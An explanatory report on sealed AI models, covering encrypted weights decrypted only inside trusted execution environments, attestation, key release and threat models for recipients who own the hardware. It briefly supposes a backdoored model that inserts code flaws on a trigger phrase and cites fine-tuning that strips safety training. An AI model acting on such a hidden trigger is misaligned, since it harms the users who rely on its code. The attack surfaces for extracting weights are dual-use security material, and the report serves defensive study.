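# Sealed AI models: running protected weights inside trusted execution environments on the recipient's own hardware

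## What a sealed model is and what it is meant to achieve

A sealed model is an AI model that its developer delivers in encrypted form to someone else's computer, where it can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. The recipient owns the computer and can use the model's answers, but the design is meant to stop them from copying the model, changing it, or using it after the developer withdraws permission.

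Sealing a model is meant to protect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Running a trained model is called inference. The computer turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication, and turns the result into text or an image. Inference costs very little compared with training. It needs little beyond the weights and some fairly standard software, so whoever has a readable copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

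### Three ways to provide a model

A developer can keep the weights in its own data centre and answer requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). It can then decide who gets an answer, watch for misuse, and repair or retire the model. However, customers have to send their documents outside their own premises. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a prompt is encrypted on the network and on disk, but ordinarily not while a model processes it. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relays a report that some large companies are limiting their use of outside models for fear of exposing intellectual property.

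The developer can instead publish the weights. Customers can then run the model on their own hardware and keep their data there, but the developer permanently loses control of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can download the weights, copy them and pass them on indefinitely. A licence offers weak protection. The same policy paper cites allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, even though Meta's terms explicitly forbade it.

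The safeguards in a published model are weak protection too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning (further training on new data) with ten hostile examples compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on the open-weight Llama-2. The weakness therefore comes from access to fine-tuning, which a developer can provide without publishing the weights. But OpenAI can police or close its fine-tuning service, while nobody can control how people fine-tune published weights on their own computers.

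NVIDIA, the main maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, proposes sealed delivery as a way to protect both developers and their customers. According to its reference architecture for developers of proprietary models, a cloud API protects the developer's intellectual property but not the customer's data, and open weights on the customer's machines do the reverse. Confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs, protects both.

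NVIDIA sells the hardware, and "both" describes the purpose of the design. It is not a test result. The comparison also leaves out who can change the model and who can take it back, which are the questions that worry policy writers most. With those added it looks like this:

| | Cloud API | Open weights | Sealed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Developer's servers | Any machine, in readable form | Recipient's machine, readable only inside the TEE |
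| Who can read the prompts | Developer and customer | Recipient | Recipient |
| Can the user retrain the model? | Only through a service the developer offers | Yes | Only if the sealed software allows it |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No | That is the intention |
| Interests protected, according to NVIDIA | Developer's | Customer's | Both |

The second row doesn't show what the developer gives up. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither inputs nor outputs, and the customer decides what operational data anyone may log. This matters little to a developer worried only about theft, but one worried about misuse can't notice it and has to rely on whatever refusals and filters are included in the sealed package. In that respect, a sealed model is less safe than the same model behind an API, even if the TEE works perfectly.

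### How a computer can run what its owner cannot read

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use by a processor. Encryption has protected the first two for years. Ordinary encryption cannot protect weights in use, because the arithmetic of inference needs their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet handle inference at the necessary scale and speed. A readable copy of the weights therefore has to exist somewhere in the recipient's machine, and the developer can try to control where.

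On a normal computer, the operating system can read everything in memory, including a model's weights. So can an administrator or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to block their access to the protected memory and to disable debugging tools that could trace the program. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how the processor also encrypts data on its way to the memory chips, using keys fused into the silicon.

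TEEs differ in how much they enclose. An enclave, in the strict sense, protects a single program. The standard example is Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015. Many writers use "enclave" loosely for any TEE. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, so existing software can run inside it as usual. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer, gives Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as examples.

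All of these are features of the CPU, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs. An attacker who can read the GPU's memory can take the weights from there, however well the CPU is protected. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. It shipped with this feature in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1. Before then, sealed delivery of a very large model was hardly practical.

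A distant developer also needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and contains the right software. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, called a measurement. This hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret attestation key, and the developer's side verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value. This exchange is called remote attestation. Once it succeeds, a service called a key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights.

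Attestation identifies the software and the hardware, but it does not show that the approved software is free of bugs, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges.

### Who has proposed it, and why

The idea grew out of worry about theft. In May 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels for protecting them. The experts they consulted agreed overwhelmingly on only two points, elsiejang1 notes, and the value of confidential computing was one of them. For the fourth level, the first of the two meant to withstand state-sponsored groups, the RAND report set three conditions:

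1. The TEE includes protections against physical attack.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only audited and signed code fixed in advance, and that code outputs the model's responses and nothing else.

The report added that the GPUs available at the time did not meet the first condition. This matters much more for sealed models than for defending against thieves, which was the report's subject.

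Using the same technology to hide a model's weights from the customer who runs it is a further step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic took this step in a June 2025 white paper, which listed deploying models on customers' premises "without sharing the model with the customer" among the uses of confidential inference. A more recent proposal, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), would tie licensed weights to a single device so that nobody could move them to another. It describes this as a new direction for TEEs, as far as its authors know. Binding a licence to one device may be new, but the 2025 white paper had already included hiding the weights from the customer.

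NVIDIA names theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. A developer that could rule out this risk could sell to customers it now has to turn away. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that in October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing technology for frontier developers who want to run their models on other companies' servers while managing their own software.

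Customers have their own reasons to want sealed models. Hospitals and banks often have to keep data on their own premises, which in practice has restricted them to open models or models they build themselves. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* argues that they should not have to choose between those models and the risks of a cloud service. Sealed delivery would also let heavy users avoid paying per request, but only if the developer agrees to charge another way.

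Policy writers start from a different goal, which is to widen access to capable models without releasing them irrevocably. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system with open weights for most models. Riskier models would be available either as downloads restricted to vetted researchers or in sandboxes, where people can work with a model without touching its raw weights. Gomes explicitly mentions TEEs and argues that restricting access without offering a governed alternative increases demand for smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised providers. Gomes's proposals include tying the most capable models to attested machines, so that nobody can run unauthorised copies, and requiring the hardware to check in periodically with an oversight body. A missed check-in would limit what the hardware can do without shutting it down immediately.

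Sealed models may not give Gomes the benefits of open models described in the paper. Its case for open weights rests largely on poorer countries being able to download a small model, adapt it and run it on conventional servers without anyone's permission. A sealed model needs recent, expensive hardware and runs only while a foreign developer permits it. Keeping the data in the country has some value, but the country would still depend on the developer. Sealed delivery looks like a better substitute for the cloud API than for open weights.

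American export policy is another reason to seal models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes the export of complete AI systems, including models, to allied countries. elsiejang1 observes that this puts weights in data centres where local employees or state agencies might try to take them, and recommends GPU-level protection as part of the answer. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) also sees promise in using hardware to restrict AI deployments, but doubts whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

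### An adversary who owns the machine

Those assumptions come from a different problem, since confidential computing on servers is usually meant to protect a customer from a cloud operator. When Apple adopted NVIDIA's technology for its Private Cloud Compute, which processes users' AI requests on remote servers, NVIDIA said the benefit was that not even the system's builders could look at people's conversations. Such an operator is mostly a theoretical adversary, because it has contracts and a reputation to lose and rarely wants to take its own servers apart.

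Sealed delivery uses the same hardware with the roles reversed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) allows for this case in its account of trusted computing, where a program's owner may want to hide its internal state from the user. With a sealed model, the user also holds the hardware, and so can work on it in private for years and buy more of the same chips to practise on. Every recipient of a given model gets the same weights, and a leak is as permanent as publication, so one successful extraction is enough and the model is only as well protected as its least protected copy.

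NVIDIA's published threat model for confidential containers, one packaging of this technology, treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. NVIDIA promises that memory inspection, disk scraping and administrators' debugging tools will reveal nothing. The risks it excludes include application bugs and an operator who switches the workload off. It does not mention an owner who opens the server, either as a threat it covers or as one it excludes. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, states that physical probing can still recover readable weights from that memory, even on a GPU that supports confidential computing.

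Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report as grading attackers by their resources, from opportunistic criminals up to nation states. This works for a guarded data centre, where an attacker needs an insider or a break-in to reach the hardware. Even a poor or unskilled recipient has the hardware from the first day, so for sealed models it is more useful to classify attackers by what they can access.

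A software attacker controls everything on the machine outside the TEE, including the operating system, the disks and the network connection. This attacker can stop and restart the TEE, delay its messages or give it old files, but does not physically open the machine. TEEs mainly defend against this kind of attacker. A remote hacker who gains administrator rights has much the same powers, so evidence from ordinary cloud security applies here too.

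A bench attacker can open the server and attach cheap equipment, but leaves the chips intact. The typical tool is an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Almost any company that could afford a server for a large model could also afford to hire someone with these skills, so a sealed model should be judged against at least a bench attacker.

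A laboratory attacker has the equipment of a chip laboratory and can cut into the processor to probe its circuits or read the keys inside. Few organisations can do this. The work tends to destroy chips, but an attacker who owns the hardware can buy replacements and needs to succeed with only one.

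## How the weights are delivered, unlocked and run

All of these attackers face the same delivery procedure, and each step blocks something the machine's owner could otherwise do. NVIDIA describes the procedure in two reference architectures (blueprints for others to build from), last updated in June 2026. One covers virtual machines on a customer's own servers, and the other covers Kubernetes, software for running programs across a group of servers.

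### Packing the model

The developer first builds a disk image for the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the inference server, GPU libraries, a program that collects attestation evidence, and a few pieces of startup and housekeeping code. Remote login is disabled because anyone who logged in would be inside the protected area, where memory encryption would not stop them from copying the decrypted weights. The documentation for NVIDIA FLARE, NVIDIA's software for joint training by several organisations, therefore calls a confidential virtual machine alone "insufficient to protect model IP".

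The developer encrypts the weights separately. The encrypted files can be included in the image, kept on the recipient's storage, or downloaded from a server after the machine starts. A common method is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held in a key management system (KMS), encrypts the first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep the encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them. The recipient of a sealed model has those files from the start.

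Finally, the developer writes a release policy and gives it to the key broker along with the key. The policy lists the approved measurements and the hardware, firmware and GPU state that the developer will accept. Without the policy, the broker could verify that a TEE was genuine but would have no basis for withholding the key from one running a program that prints out the weights.

### Starting the machine

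The recipient prepares the firmware and host operating system, assigns GPUs to the virtual machine and launches the developer's image. The measurement covers the whole boot chain, from the bootloader and kernel to the drivers and inference server. If it covered only the inference server, the recipient could swap in a kernel that copies memory, and the attestation would still pass. Launch settings are also measured, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the key to stay locked if someone changes the virtual firmware or the number of virtual processors.

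Kubernetes adds a difficulty because its administrators can ordinarily open a command line inside any running program. In the Kubernetes version, an open-source tool called Kata Containers wraps each unit of work in its own confidential virtual machine. An agent inside that machine enforces a fixed policy that blocks such access. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes includes this policy in the evidence because the recipient could otherwise substitute a more permissive one. NVIDIA warns that ordinary settings passed in by Kubernetes can still be manipulated.

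The open-source Kubernetes stack reached general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Red Hat's commercial version offers the confidential GPU features only as a technology preview.

The recipient also has to switch every GPU in the server to confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that this mode disables the chip's debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. It also limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health. In ordinary mode, the recipient could use these tools to access what is running on the GPU.

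### Bringing the GPU into the protected area

The GPU starts outside the trusted execution environment, and the CPU blocks it, like other devices, from reading the virtual machine's private memory. The PCIe link between the two chips is also exposed, and engineers routinely record traffic on such links with bus analysers. If the weights crossed the link unencrypted, the recipient could record the entire model as it loaded.

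The driver inside the virtual machine therefore opens an encrypted session with the GPU's firmware. The two sides agree on a master secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone listening in. They then derive separate session keys from it for different channels, such as commands and memory transfers, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA leaves many of the details undocumented, so the researchers pieced this account together from patents, talks and their own experiments on an H100.

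Once the session keys are in place, weights reach the GPU through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the CPU and GPU can both use. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU then fetches the block and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The host can read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted. Hardware firewalls keep the host out of the protected region, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes.

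The cipher, AES-GCM, takes a 256-bit session key $K$, a message $M_i$ and a number $IV_i$ that changes with every message, and produces a ciphertext $C_i$ and a tag $T_i$:

$$(C_i, T_i) = \text{AES-GCM}_K(IV_i, M_i)$$

If $IV_i$ stayed the same, two identical messages would produce identical ciphertexts, and an observer could spot the repetition. Without the tag, the host could alter the encrypted weights on their way to the GPU and introduce unnoticed errors. The receiver also keeps its own count of messages, so a recorded message fails the tag check if someone resends it.

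According to the presentation slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, commands sent to the GPU are encrypted, but the bookkeeping data of their queue is not. On newer machines, the hardware can encrypt the PCIe link directly if both the CPU and a Blackwell GPU support it. This is faster and removes the need for the bounce buffer.

A large model usually needs several GPUs, which exchange data over a separate connection called NVLink. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the eight-GPU confidential mode encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but not NVLink traffic. Blackwell encrypts both, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A developer worried about probes inside the server could therefore require Blackwell GPUs in the release policy.

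### Asking for the key

The virtual machine is now running, but it holds no secret yet. When it requests the decryption key, it first receives a nonce, a random value valid for one request, which it must include in the evidence it sends back. Without the nonce, the recipient could record the evidence from a properly configured machine, change the software, and send the recording whenever the broker requested evidence.

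The CPU signs a report containing the virtual machine's measurement, and the GPU signs one about its own firmware and state. Gu and colleagues trace the GPU's signature to an identity key that the manufacturer burns into the chip, where only one security processor can access it.

The recipient controls the network, so the broker also needs to know who will receive its reply. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one, the transport key, in its signed evidence. In simplified form, with $m$ for the measurement, $n$ for the nonce, $pk$ for the transport key and $AK$ for the attestation key, the evidence is

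$$\text{Sign}_{AK}(m, n, pk)$$

and the broker replies with the decryption key encrypted under $pk$. If the transport key travelled outside the signature, the recipient could forward honest evidence from an honest virtual machine, attach a public key of their own, and receive the decryption key in a form they could read.

A shared nonce shows that the CPU and GPU reports are both fresh, but not that they come from the same machine, because someone could pass the nonce to a properly configured GPU elsewhere. The design has to rely on the driver inside the measured virtual machine to get the report from the GPU it is actually using, so the GPU evidence is only as trustworthy as the CPU evidence. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude, more generally, that a compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

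### Checking the evidence and releasing the key

NVIDIA's Kubernetes design uses Trustee, an open-source package that splits the broker's work among three services. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, one handles requests and releases keys, one verifies evidence, and one stores the known-good measurements. By default, Trustee rejects any request without valid evidence from a TEE.

The verifier has several things to check:

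- Certificates have to link each signature to the chip vendor. Otherwise anyone could invent an attestation key and sign a false report with it. For a GPU the chain contains five certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.
- None of those certificates may be on the vendor's revocation list. Without this check, a chip would go on receiving keys after the vendor learned that its attestation key had leaked.
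- The GPU's driver and firmware have to match reference values from NVIDIA. The check fails if NVIDIA has no reference values for the installed version, as a second NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* page explains.
- The nonce has to be the one issued for this request, and the measurements and GPU state have to satisfy the developer's policy.

The developer has to keep the policy up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone brings back a retired image with a known security flaw. The image's measurement is correct and the hardware's signature on it is valid, so the attack works unless the developer has removed that image from the policy's approved list.

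According to NVIDIA, the verifier can also pass evidence to services run by chip vendors, such as NVIDIA or Intel. A site with no internet connection can't do this, so NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for virtual machines recommends storing the GPU reference data locally in advance. If the site also uses a stored revocation list, a chip that the vendor revoked after the list was last updated will still pass.

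Once the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the decryption key.

### Who runs the key broker

These checks don't protect the weights if the recipient can tell the broker to skip them. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines, the developer places its keys and policy in an "on-prem KMS", which in a self-hosted deployment presumably means one at the recipient's site. This lets the model start without contacting the developer. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the developer controls the KMS and only software rules protect it, the host is technically able to decrypt the weights. For example, they describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the KMS policy to grant themselves access. With a sealed model, the recipient's own administrator could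 make the same change without taking over an account.

A KMS at the recipient's site therefore needs its own hardware protection, and the developer must control its policy. NVIDIA partly provides for this. Its version built with the security company Fortanix gives the developer control of the policy, and its open-source Kubernetes stack leaves the key vault to separate hardware-backed products. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* tells customers to run the broker on a separate cluster in a trusted environment, which for a sealed model must be one the developer trusts.

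Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key management service (KMS). A cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient, but anyone who compromises the provider or the account can change the KMS policy. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer must then build it securely and protect its connection to the outside world. The third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this effectively necessary to meet the RAND report's two highest security levels, but some confidential virtual machines lack the permanent storage that would make this setup easy.

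For most sealed models, the developer's own machine looks like the best place to run the KMS. The developer can then log every key release and keep the KMS offline until someone needs it, but the recipient has to connect to that machine whenever the model starts.

### Loading the model and answering prompts

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again under the session keys, and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them. The weights are therefore unencrypted in the memory of both TEEs, and an attacker needs to break into only one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The CPU would then pass along data it could not decrypt, and would not need a TEE.

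Prompts arrive over an encrypted web connection. In the Fortanix version, the inference server gets the certificate for this connection only after attestation, which prevents another program on the network from posing as the model and collecting prompts. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results to be inside the attested area. A cache of intermediate results on an ordinary server, for example, would expose data that the rest of the system encrypts.

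NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also blocks general internet access and allows connections only to a few services, such as the key broker. This protects the recipient's data from an image that might try to send it to the developer. It does little to protect the weights, because the recipient runs the firewall and can open it. The developer therefore has to rely on the software inside the image to return only answers. A flaw in how that software reads its input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable.

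The keys that protect the virtual machine's and GPU's memory disappear when the machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The model must then go through attestation again before restarting. A developer can therefore prevent the next start by disabling the decryption key, but stopping a model that is already running requires another mechanism, such as a lease.

NVIDIA tested the Fortanix version on a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which together have about 760 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, that is enough for a model with several hundred billion weights, but not for one with a few trillion.

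### A policy and a machine that fails it

Suppose a developer delivers a sealed model to a bank under a policy with four conditions. The bank's server has eight GPUs. A technician investigating slow responses has left one in CC-DevTools, a mode for software developers that keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters.

| Condition | Evidence from the bank's server | Result |
|---|---|---|
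| An AMD SEV-SNP processor with approved firmware and no revoked certificates | Matches | Pass |
| The measurement of the approved virtual machine image | Matches | Pass |
| The nonce from the current request | Present in the CPU and GPU reports | Pass |
| All GPUs in full confidential mode | Seven in full mode, one in CC-DevTools | Fail |

The broker releases nothing, so the weights stay encrypted on the disk, and the bank's operator gets an error about the GPU's state. To fix it, the technician has to change the mode, reset the GPU and restart the virtual machine, which then responds to a new nonce.

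After passing the check, the bank also can't switch the GPU back to watch the model run. According to Gu and colleagues, a mode change takes effect only after a reset, which destroys the keys.

NVIDIA also requires a refusal when the verifier's reference data has expired, so a bank could lose access to its model at the next restart even if nobody has altered its machine.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

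The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposes instead that the TEE image contain a generic loader that can fetch, decrypt and run many models. Everything particular to one model, including its architecture, arrives in the encrypted package with the weights. The loader contains none of the developer's secrets, because the recipient could find them by inspecting the image. An ordinary program outside the TEE launches the loader and passes messages to it, and nobody has to trust that program with the weights.

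In NVIDIA's design, the developer's image can contain proprietary serving code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, but that high-security customers may want a review. It also lists a malicious image from the developer among the threats the design does not cover.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the loader's source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, because whoever compiles the loader could add code that isn't in the source. In a reproducible build, a second party compiles the same source and checks that the result is identical. The recipient can then confirm that the loader won't leak prompts, and the developer can confirm that it won't leak weights, whichever of them built it.

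This design is more convincing for two parties who distrust each other, because a small loader that rarely changes gives them less code to inspect and fewer measurements to approve. But the developer has to disclose how its inference software works, and it may consider that knowledge almost as valuable as the weights. On NVIDIA hardware the loader would also need some of NVIDIA's closed libraries, which neither party can compile from source.

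### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for delivering sealed models. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the release includes a preview of the specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests. The developer signs a manifest of the conditions a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the aim as protecting "the model from the customer".

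The exchange closely resembles NVIDIA's. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from the broker. Attestation from the CPU, and from the GPU if the conditions require it, ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and a transport key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can use it.

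Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel machines in the Azure and Google clouds. This is some evidence that the protocol works with real attestations from all three vendors. However, the AMD and Intel machines were in cloud data centres, so those runs did not test the case where the recipient owns the machine. A successful exchange also does not show how well the system would resist an attack. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of comparison that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for the loader.

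The public tests establish much less about hardware. All 91 tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, use synthetic evidence, which the test software produces with made-up certificate authorities in place of those of AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. The tests skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key.

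Because the evidence is synthetic, anyone can run the tests on a laptop, and the test writers can create expired or forged certificates, which a chip vendor is unlikely to issue. The tests can show that the broker's code makes the right decision about a given piece of evidence, but not that a real processor produces truthful evidence or keeps the weights secret, because no real processor is involved. NVIDIA offers a similar test for Trustee, in which a program sends fake evidence and should be refused.

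To know whether a particular server works, a developer has to test that server. NVIDIA's acceptance tests do this with a harmless sample key, which the approved machine should receive only if its image is unaltered and its GPU is in the right mode. These tests can't detect whether someone has already extracted an attestation key from a chip, because a report forged with that key carries a valid signature.

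## What the design requires developer, chip vendor and recipient to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip vendor whose keys authenticate it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to confidential inference: the model owner, the data owner, and the service provider that runs the computers. The model and data owners want to keep their secrets without trusting anyone else. This requires the service provider to guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly.

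With a sealed model, the recipient owns the data and also acts as the service provider. The developer wants to keep the recipient away from the weights, so it can't accept the recipient's guarantee and needs one from the chip vendor.

| Who trusts | Whom | For what | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chip vendors | Secret root keys, honest firmware, chips that match the design | Someone forges an attestation or reads protected memory, and copies the weights |
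| Developer | Recipient | Not attacking the hardware in ways the chips can't withstand | The same |
| Recipient | Chip vendors | True reports of which program is running, and protection of prompts from intruders | A different program runs, or prompts leak |
| Recipient | Developer | A program that behaves as promised, and continued release of keys | Bad answers, leaked documents, or a model that won't start |
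| Chip vendor | Developer and recipient | Installing security updates and refusing outdated firmware | Known flaws remain usable, and the vendor's reputation suffers |

The chip vendor risks the least. A failure may cost it sales, but it costs the developer the weights.

### What the developer needs from the chip vendor

Confidential computing aims to let a user trust only the software inside the enclave and the hardware underneath, according to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Trusting the hardware includes trusting the vendor's secret keys, the firmware it signs and the factories that make its chips.

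Vendors certify their chips through a chain of keys. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes AMD's chain, in which a root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a key unique to each chip. If someone steals one chip's key, AMD can revoke that chip. If someone stole the root key, they could certify chips that don't exist, and AMD would have to replace the root key and recertify every genuine chip.

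Attestation depends on firmware as well as hardware. AMD's firmware derives the attestation key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware's version, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF. The same firmware signs the attestation reports, so a malicious version could sign a report for software that isn't running.

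Vendors can also be wrong about how much their customers have to trust. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* models Intel TDX mathematically, including its initialisation phase. Integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed in the model when only the components on Intel's list of trusted parts were assumed to be trustworthy. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol and missed this.

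A chip vendor's honest mistakes can also undermine the design. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that let some instructions return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. If a virtual machine built its transport key from such numbers, its attestation would be valid, but an attacker might guess the key. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this has happened to any particular system.

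Finally, the developer has to trust the factory that made the recipient's chips, because the developer usually never handles them. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?* describes a team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy that is looking for ways to open chips and detect tampering. This could help a vendor or a government check samples, but it can't rule out tampering in the particular chip in a recipient's server, because that chip has to stay intact to run the model.

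### Running a program the recipient cannot inspect

The recipient relies on the same vendors, and the isolation that keeps its administrators away from the weights also stops them from watching what the developer's program does with the recipient's documents.

The open code and reproducible builds that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend would let the recipient check that the program doesn't log prompts. They can't show how the model will behave, because that depends on the weights, which stay secret.

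A developer could train a model to give worse answers to a competitor, or to insert a security flaw into code when a certain phrase appears. The recipient of a sealed model can only look for such behavior by trying prompts and reading the answers. With open weights, it could also examine the model's internal calculations or retrain the model, though such a trigger would still be hard to find.

The recipient also needs to know that it received the right model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies, define this requirement for cloud services. If $M^*$ is the model the customer paid for and $S$ is the system that actually answers, then for every prompt $x$

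$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions of answers and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Attesting the serving software doesn't establish this, because the weights arrive in separate encrypted files. If the evidence also included a hash of the weights, the recipient could check that its model was the one an outside evaluator had tested. That requires the developer's cooperation. None of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider that Zhou and colleagues reviewed can be adopted by customers on their own.

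The recipient's control of the network is probably its best protection against leaks. But even if the recipient blocks every connection except the one to the key broker, a dishonest program could hide pieces of a prompt in the encrypted messages it sends there, which the recipient can't read. The recipient could allow the connection only at startup, before anyone has entered a prompt. However, if the developer grants permission only as a lease, which the TEE has to renew at fixed intervals, the connection must reopen after the model has seen confidential documents.

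The model's answers can also leak data. A model could write a web link containing part of a document, and an employee who clicked it would send that text to whoever runs the website. The firewall therefore has to cover the computers where people read the answers, as well as the server.

### Two vendors and many recipients

Most sealed models will depend on a CPU from Intel or AMD and a GPU from NVIDIA. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* tested an Intel TDX processor with an NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, using verification services from both vendors. In the usual design, the weights are readable inside both chips, so the protections on both have to hold.

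Suppose the CPU vendor's protection has a 10% chance of failing during the model's useful life and the GPU vendor's has a 5% chance. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.95) = 0.145$$

or 14.5%. Correlation changes this only slightly. If the GPU protection fails only when the CPU protection also fails, the chance is 10%. If they never fail together, it is 15%. In no case does the second vendor make the weights safer than the CPU alone would.

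The number of recipients matters much more. Suppose a developer delivers the same model to 200 recipients, and each independently has a 1% chance of extracting the weights. Again the numbers are illustrative. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

To bring this down to 10%, the developer would have to reduce each recipient's chance to about 1 in 1,900.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because the recipients use the same few kinds of chip. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a practical attack exists, that each recipient would then have a 10% chance of carrying it out, and that nobody could leak the weights otherwise. Each recipient's overall chance of leaking them is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 87% to about 10%. If the attack exists, about 20 recipients succeed on average. This is still better for the developer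 than independent failures, because one leak does nearly all the damage. But the comparison assumes that each recipient's chance stays at 1%, and a published attack would raise it for everyone.

Recipients also differ in skill and motive. If 199 of them each have a 0.1% chance of extracting the weights and one intelligence agency has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%, mostly because of the agency. Choosing recipients carefully could reduce the risk more than limiting their number.

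### What a vendor can do, or a government can make it do

The vendor's failures so far have been accidental, but it could also deliberately sign firmware that leaks memory or reports false measurements. The developer's release policy would reject an unknown version, but the vendor could give the malicious build the same version number as an approved one. Someone would still have to install it on the recipient's machine, so the most dangerous case is a vendor and a recipient working together.

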